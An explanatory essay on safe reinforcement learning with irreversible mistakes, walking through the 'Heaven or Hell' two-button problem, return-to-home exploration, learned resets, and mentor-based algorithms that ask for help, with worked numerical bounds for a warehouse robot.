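Suppose the warehouse robot starts its deployment in front of two identical buttons. One opens the door to the warehouse, where the robot earns 1 per step and does no harm. The other locks it in a fire exit, where it earns nothing and commits a violation at every step. Both choices are permanent. Waiting earns nothing and does no harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

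In one possible world the left button is the good one, and in the other the right button is. The worlds look the same until the robot presses a button, so it presses left first with the same probability p in both, and right first with probability at most 1 − p. It therefore reaches the warehouse with probability p in one world and at most 1 − p in the other, and the smaller of these is at most one half. Over 10,000 steps, the expected loss in the world where it does worse is at least about 5,000, half of what the robot could have earned. The proportion stays the same for longer deployments, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per step will shrink to zero.

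A cost limit doesn't help either. The robot can meet any budget, even zero, by never pressing a button, but then it does no work.

### How the standard theories avoid the problem

Theories that guarantee a vanishing average loss have to exclude this case or measure loss differently. With a reset every 100 steps, a robot that presses the wrong button loses 99 steps of reward, then starts again in front of the buttons and chooses correctly in every later episode.

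Weakly communicating models exclude this case because the robot can get back out of the fire exit. If getting out takes 200 steps on average, pressing the wrong button loses the robot about 200 steps of reward once. This loss is 2% of a 10,000-step run and 0.02% of a million-step run, so the average loss per step approaches zero as the run gets longer.

Some theories of discounted learning allow traps but compare the agent at each step with the best policy from its current state, even if a better agent would never have entered that state. With γ = 0.99, pressing the wrong button counts as a loss of 99, the discounted value of the work the robot can no longer do. Later steps add no loss, because all actions in the fire exit are equally bad. The measured loss therefore stays at 99, although the robot loses 9,999 over its lifetime. Plaut and colleagues object that by this standard an agent in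 "Hell" counts as successful.

Research on CMDPs more often assumes that the agent has some knowledge in advance. It may know exactly which actions are unsafe, or it may have a safe baseline policy, as in the zero-overrun results for episodic problems. In front of the buttons, the safe baseline is to wait, but the robot can't learn which button to press by waiting.

### Keeping a way back

A robot can also limit its exploration to places from which it can probably return. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to a novice pilot who keeps a model helicopter low enough to land safely if it has to be shut down. Their agent starts with a belief, which assigns a probability to each way the environment might work. Moldovan and Abbeel suppose that an operator recalls the agent at a random step, and they require the agent to have at least a chosen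 probability, the safety level, of then getting back to its home state.

They show by counterexample why simpler definitions fail:

- A list of safe states isn't enough, because the same state and action can be part of both a safe plan and an unsafe one.
- It isn't enough that a way back exists in every possible world if the agent doesn't know which route is the right one. It needs a single return plan that works across enough of these worlds.
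- Planning with average transition probabilities can hide a trap.

The last problem could arise with a door that either always opens from the inside or never does, with equal probability. A robot that plans as if each attempt had a 50% chance of success would expect to get out after a few attempts, but half of such robots would never get out.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets their condition is NP-hard, so they use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It combines the average probabilities with a penalty for uncertainty. For the door, the penalty lowers the estimated chance of return to zero, although the true chance is one half. The agent may therefore avoid places that would have met the safety level, but if the belief is right, it never accepts a plan that falls short of that level. In simulation, the method explored grids of up to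 50 by 100 squares.

A designer with a single long deployment would need to examine how the random recall is timed. Moldovan and Abbeel give it the same probability at every step, which is equivalent to discounting. With γ = 0.99, a plan that makes return impossible at step 1,000 fails the test with a probability of only 0.000043. They note that a fixed recall time would also work. Their algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the current state as the new home, so the safety level applies to each plan rather than to the whole lifetime.

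The return condition doesn't solve the two-button problem. Neither button lets the robot return to its starting point, so the condition rules out both, even if the robot knows which one leads to the warehouse. More generally, the condition treats every irreversible step as unsafe, including beneficial ones.

An agent that can always return may still do harm on the way, so *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires both a safe route and a way back. It tests this on a simulated rover in a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a crater and a hill. A rover that ignored the need to return soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Another considered return paths but not safety, and every state was reachable in its model. A rover with both requirements explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater.

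### Learning how to undo a task

Moldovan and Abbeel's method needs a belief about the environment and a model small enough to plan with exactly. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, replaced both with neural networks. Their agent learns a forward policy for the task and a reset policy that takes it back to a starting state. Before each forward action, the agent estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent skips the action and switches to the reset policy (an early abort). If the reset policy fails after a set number of attempts, a person has to reset the system by hand.

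The researchers counted these manual resets in simulated tasks. In one task, a robot arm pushes a puck to a target and can knock it out of reach. The agent eventually earned the same reward as one trained with ordinary episodes, with half as many manual resets. In another task, where a simulated cheetah runs along a cliff, the agent needed about a tenth as many resets as the ordinarily trained one and earned more reward, because it spent less time stuck after falls. In a small grid world, raising the abort threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

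Errors in the reset estimates can still lead the agent into a trap, so in most experiments it trained 20 separate estimates and stopped if any was too low. With only one estimate, it failed to learn the puck task and still needed many manual resets.

Reducing manual resets helps in a laboratory, where somebody can perform them, but an agent deployed alone may not survive the first time it needs one. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. For example, the robot in front of the buttons would learn to avoid the fire exit after getting stuck in it.

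Later research on learned resets often focused on faster learning. *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes RISC, in which the agent switches between its two policies when it is confident that it can reach its current goal. This gives it more practice in unfamiliar regions, whereas an early abort sends it back to familiar ones. Robot-arm tests by Shaik and Venkataraman in 2026 confirmed that traps remain a problem for agents without resets.

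### Treating a needed reset as a cost

Nguyen and Cheng prove a guarantee for an agent that is reset only after a failure. Each reset has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is zero. The learning algorithm works like a game in which one player improves the policy and the other raises the penalty for a reset when the policy still leads to resets. If both learn well enough, the total number of resets and the total loss of reward grow roughly as √K over K episodes, so the proportion of episodes that need a reset falls.

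This is still a guarantee about an average. For a process with finitely many states, the bound on resets is √(S³A³H⁴K), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and K the number of episodes. With ten states, five actions and a lifetime of 100 episodes of 100 steps, the bound is about 35 million resets, although at most 100 could occur. It falls below one reset per episode only after more than 12 trillion episodes.

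The guarantee does not hold if an episode can start in a state from which failure is unavoidable. Nguyen and Cheng give an example that resembles the two buttons. The learner may fail on its first move, and the reset may then put it in a state where every action leads to another failure. From then on, it needs a reset in every episode.

### Using earlier experience in a single trial

An agent usually starts with some experience. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Live Once*, study an agent that has practised in a related environment and must then complete a task in a single trial without help. Their example is a rescue robot that knows a building from before a disaster and has to retrieve something from the ruins.

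The QWALE algorithm rewards the agent for moving towards states that resemble good states from its earlier experience. It trains a classifier to distinguish earlier data from new data, giving more weight to earlier states from which the agent expected more reward. This extra reward can guide the agent back when something unfamiliar pushes it off course.

The researchers compared QWALE with an agent that continued to train its earlier policy using a standard algorithm. Each agent had up to 200,000 steps per trial.

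| Task | What the agent had not seen before | Successes out of 10 with QWALE | Successes out of 10 with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug to a target | A new starting position for the mug | 9 | 7 |
| Crossing a plane | A strong side wind | 8 | 1 |
| Running | Hurdles | 10 | 5 |
| Closing kitchen doors | Two open doors instead of one | 8 | 6 |

QWALE did better in all four tasks and succeeded in 35 of 40 trials, against 19, although with ten trials per task the smaller differences could be due to chance. However, Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can recover from any mistake by itself. A failed trial means that the agent ran out of time, so the results are evidence about recovery from unfamiliar situations but not about avoiding traps.

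### Asking a mentor

A person who knows the warehouse could tell the robot which button to press. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask such a mentor. In the paper, "catastrophe" means any irreparable error. At each step, the agent observes its situation and decides whether to ask. If it does, the mentor demonstrates the action they would take. The agent gets no other feedback, because nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one has happened.

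Write μ_t for the probability that the agent avoids a catastrophe at step t, if it has avoided one so far. The probability that it gets through all T steps is then

P(no catastrophe) = μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

One goal is for this product to be almost as high for the agent as for the mentor. Another is for the number of questions to grow more slowly than T, so that agents with longer deployments need help at a smaller share of steps.

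### Why a vanishing total chance is a stronger promise

In ordinary learning theory, the goal is an average loss per step that approaches zero. This guarantees little when failures are permanent. Suppose a system runs for T steps and the chance of a catastrophe at each step is 1/√T. That chance is 1% for a run of 10,000 steps and 0.1% for a run of a million, so the average loss approaches zero. But the number of steps grows faster than the risk per step falls, so a catastrophe becomes practically certain.

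| Chance of a catastrophe per step | Total chance over 100 steps | Over 10,000 steps | Over a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 99.997% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 1/T | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1/(T√T) | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The average risk per step approaches zero in all three rows, but the total risk does so only in the last. The total approaches zero only if the average shrinks faster than 1/T.

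Within a single run, the total risk cannot fall, since each step adds some risk or none. It vanishes in the sense that the total can shrink toward zero as the planned deployment gets longer. The designer chooses the algorithm's settings according to the planned length, so an agent with more steps ahead is more careful at each one and asks more questions in total.

### Which situations count as familiar

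The agent would need help forever if an answer in one situation told it nothing about others. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Formally, let x and x′ be two situations described by n numbers each, let m(x) be the mentor's action in x, and let G be a constant. Then

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ G × (distance between x and x′)

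The left side compares two actions in situation x, the one the mentor would take there and the one the mentor took in x′. For instance, if the robot has seen the mentor drive slowly over one patch of wet floor, driving slowly should be almost as safe on a very similar patch. The agent must be able to measure the distance, but it doesn't have to know G.

Plaut and colleagues prove that even a perfectly safe mentor isn't enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. In the worst case, either the agent keeps asking the mentor for help on a fixed share of steps, or a catastrophe becomes practically certain.

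The proof divides a range of situations into many short sections. In each one, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and no section gives any information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and G = 1, and the agent asks 100 questions in a million steps. The agent gets no answer for at least 99% of the sections, so it has to guess in those and is wrong about half the time. A wrong guess has an average risk of only one in 40,000, but after about 495,000 of them, the agent's chance of having avoided a catastrophe is about four in a million.

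The mentor must therefore follow a policy from a known set that is simple enough to learn. For example, the mentor might stop the robot whenever the floor is wetter than some fixed level. After a few answers from the mentor, the agent is unsure only about a narrow range around that level. The theorems are stated in terms of the set's VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, which are measures of its complexity. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of situations in which every combination of yes-or-no answers matches some policy in the set. It is suitable if no small group of situations is too likely to occur. The Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure that also covers situations an adversary chooses one by one.

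### When the agent asks

The algorithm in the 2025 paper combines a method for predicting the mentor's actions with a test of familiarity. At each step, it works as follows:

1. The agent predicts which action the mentor would take.
2. It searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that action.
3. If even that situation is further away than a radius r, the agent asks the mentor, takes the action it sees and stores the answer.
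4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.

The agent also asks at randomly chosen steps so that it can improve its predictions. When it faces the two buttons, it has no stored answers yet, so it asks before pressing either one.

The prediction method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity test limits how harmful each one can be. If the agent takes the wrong action in a familiar situation, the mentor has taken the same action somewhere within distance r. By local generalization, the mistake adds at most G × r to the risk. If M is the expected number of mistakes, then

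extra risk over the lifetime ≤ G × r × M

Asking more questions at random reduces M. A smaller radius makes each mistake less harmful but leads to more questions about unfamiliar situations. With Plaut and colleagues' settings, the extra risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), while the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). These rates leave out constants, logarithms and factors for the complexity of the mentor's policy and the range of situations. The 2024 algorithm's extra risk shrinks slightly faster, as T^(−1/(2n+1)), but its number of questions also grows faster, as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

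### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe could wait in front of the buttons forever. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a single run through a decision process with traps, while asking few questions. They answered this a year later with the same algorithm.

The measure is the difference between the total rewards the mentor and the agent earn when both start in the same state and each acts for T steps. If the mentor goes to the warehouse and the agent goes to the fire exit, the agent loses T − 1, so the measure counts the full consequences of the mistake. Local generalization is also extended to transitions. In any given state, the mentor's action for that state and the mentor's action for a similar state must lead to similar probabilities for the next state.

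The proof shows why the total chance of a serious mistake also matters for reward. As long as the agent's choices have much the same effects as the mentor's, its run resembles one of the mentor's runs and earns about as much. If the two diverge, the agent can lose at most 1 per step for the rest of the lifetime, so the expected loss is at most about T times the total extra risk. If that risk approaches zero as T grows, so does the average loss per step. If only the average risk per step approached zero, the agent could still be almost certain to fall into a trap and lose a fixed share of its reward.

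To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for processes with traps and infinitely many states. They cite two results from 2019, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues, for agents that get outside help in processes with finitely many states, where an agent could eventually ask about every state. A robot in a real warehouse never sees exactly the same situation twice, so it has to judge which situations are similar.

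### How good and how available the mentor must be

The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it ensures no more safety than the mentor provides. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe in 5% of lifetimes, an agent that performs equally well would too. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build them if no such mentor exists. The agent also copies the mentor's inefficiencies. Kosoy's agent can do better if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but Kosoy assumes that the agent has to choose among a finite number of hypotheses about its environment.

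The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. This is realistic for a surgeon who supervises a surgical robot or a driver who can take over a car, but not for a spacecraft that waits hours for a reply. The algorithm also needs a lot of supervision over a short lifetime. For situations described by a single number, it asks about 1,000 random questions in 10,000 steps, or one every ten steps. Sharma and colleagues considered human help once every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps reasonable for mostly autonomous robots, which would be far too rare for this algorithm.

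### Measuring similarity

The familiarity test fails if the agent's description of a situation leaves out something important. A dry ramp and a wet one can look almost identical on a camera image, although driving at full speed is safe only on the dry one. An agent relying on the image would count the wet ramp as familiar and wouldn't ask. A better description would include how slippery the floor is, which would put the two ramps far apart.

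Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs perfect distances, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building such a detector is still an open problem. They have reason to make this assumption, since they also show that avoiding catastrophe can be impossible without local generalization, even when the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn.

With more detailed descriptions, the agent needs many more answers for the test, because each additional number adds a dimension to the space of situations it has to cover.

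| Numbers that describe a situation | Risk factor over 10,000 steps | Question factor over 10,000 steps | Steps before the risk factor reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 2,154 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 6,579 | 10^44 |

The table shows only the powers of T, so the risk factors aren't probabilities. But they show that the guarantee offers little when the description is detailed. If the description has ten numbers, which is few for a robot with a camera, the agent would ask at about two thirds of all steps.

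### What the limits imply for 10,000 steps

The theorems describe what happens as T grows, but the warehouse robot has only 10,000 steps. Even in the simplest case, with one number per situation and every problem-dependent factor set to 1, the logarithm raises the risk factor from 0.10 to 0.92. A bound of 92% gives almost no assurance of safety, and the theorem's unstated constant could raise it further. The same calculation gives a bound of 1% only after about 10^14 steps, or ten billion of the robot's lifetimes.

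A designer can choose settings other than the ones that give these rates. The extra risk is at most G × r × M, so cutting the radius from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the bound tenfold if everything else stays the same. The agent may then need about ten times as many answers about unfamiliar situations if one number describes each situation, and up to 10^n times as many if n numbers do. Asking at every step removes the extra risk but leaves the mentor in charge throughout, which may be acceptable for a short deployment.

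Data from before deployment could reduce the number of questions the agent asks its mentor. Plaut and colleagues' agent starts without any such data, and they expect that recorded examples could improve the bounds significantly, because the agent would no longer need to ask about every region itself. They don't yet consider the algorithm ready for practical use, partly because it requires too much computation. They would also like agents to learn caution without a mentor, from mistakes that do limited harm, as people do after food poisoning. Their current model doesn't include this, and such learning wouldn't help an agent whose first mistake can't be undone.
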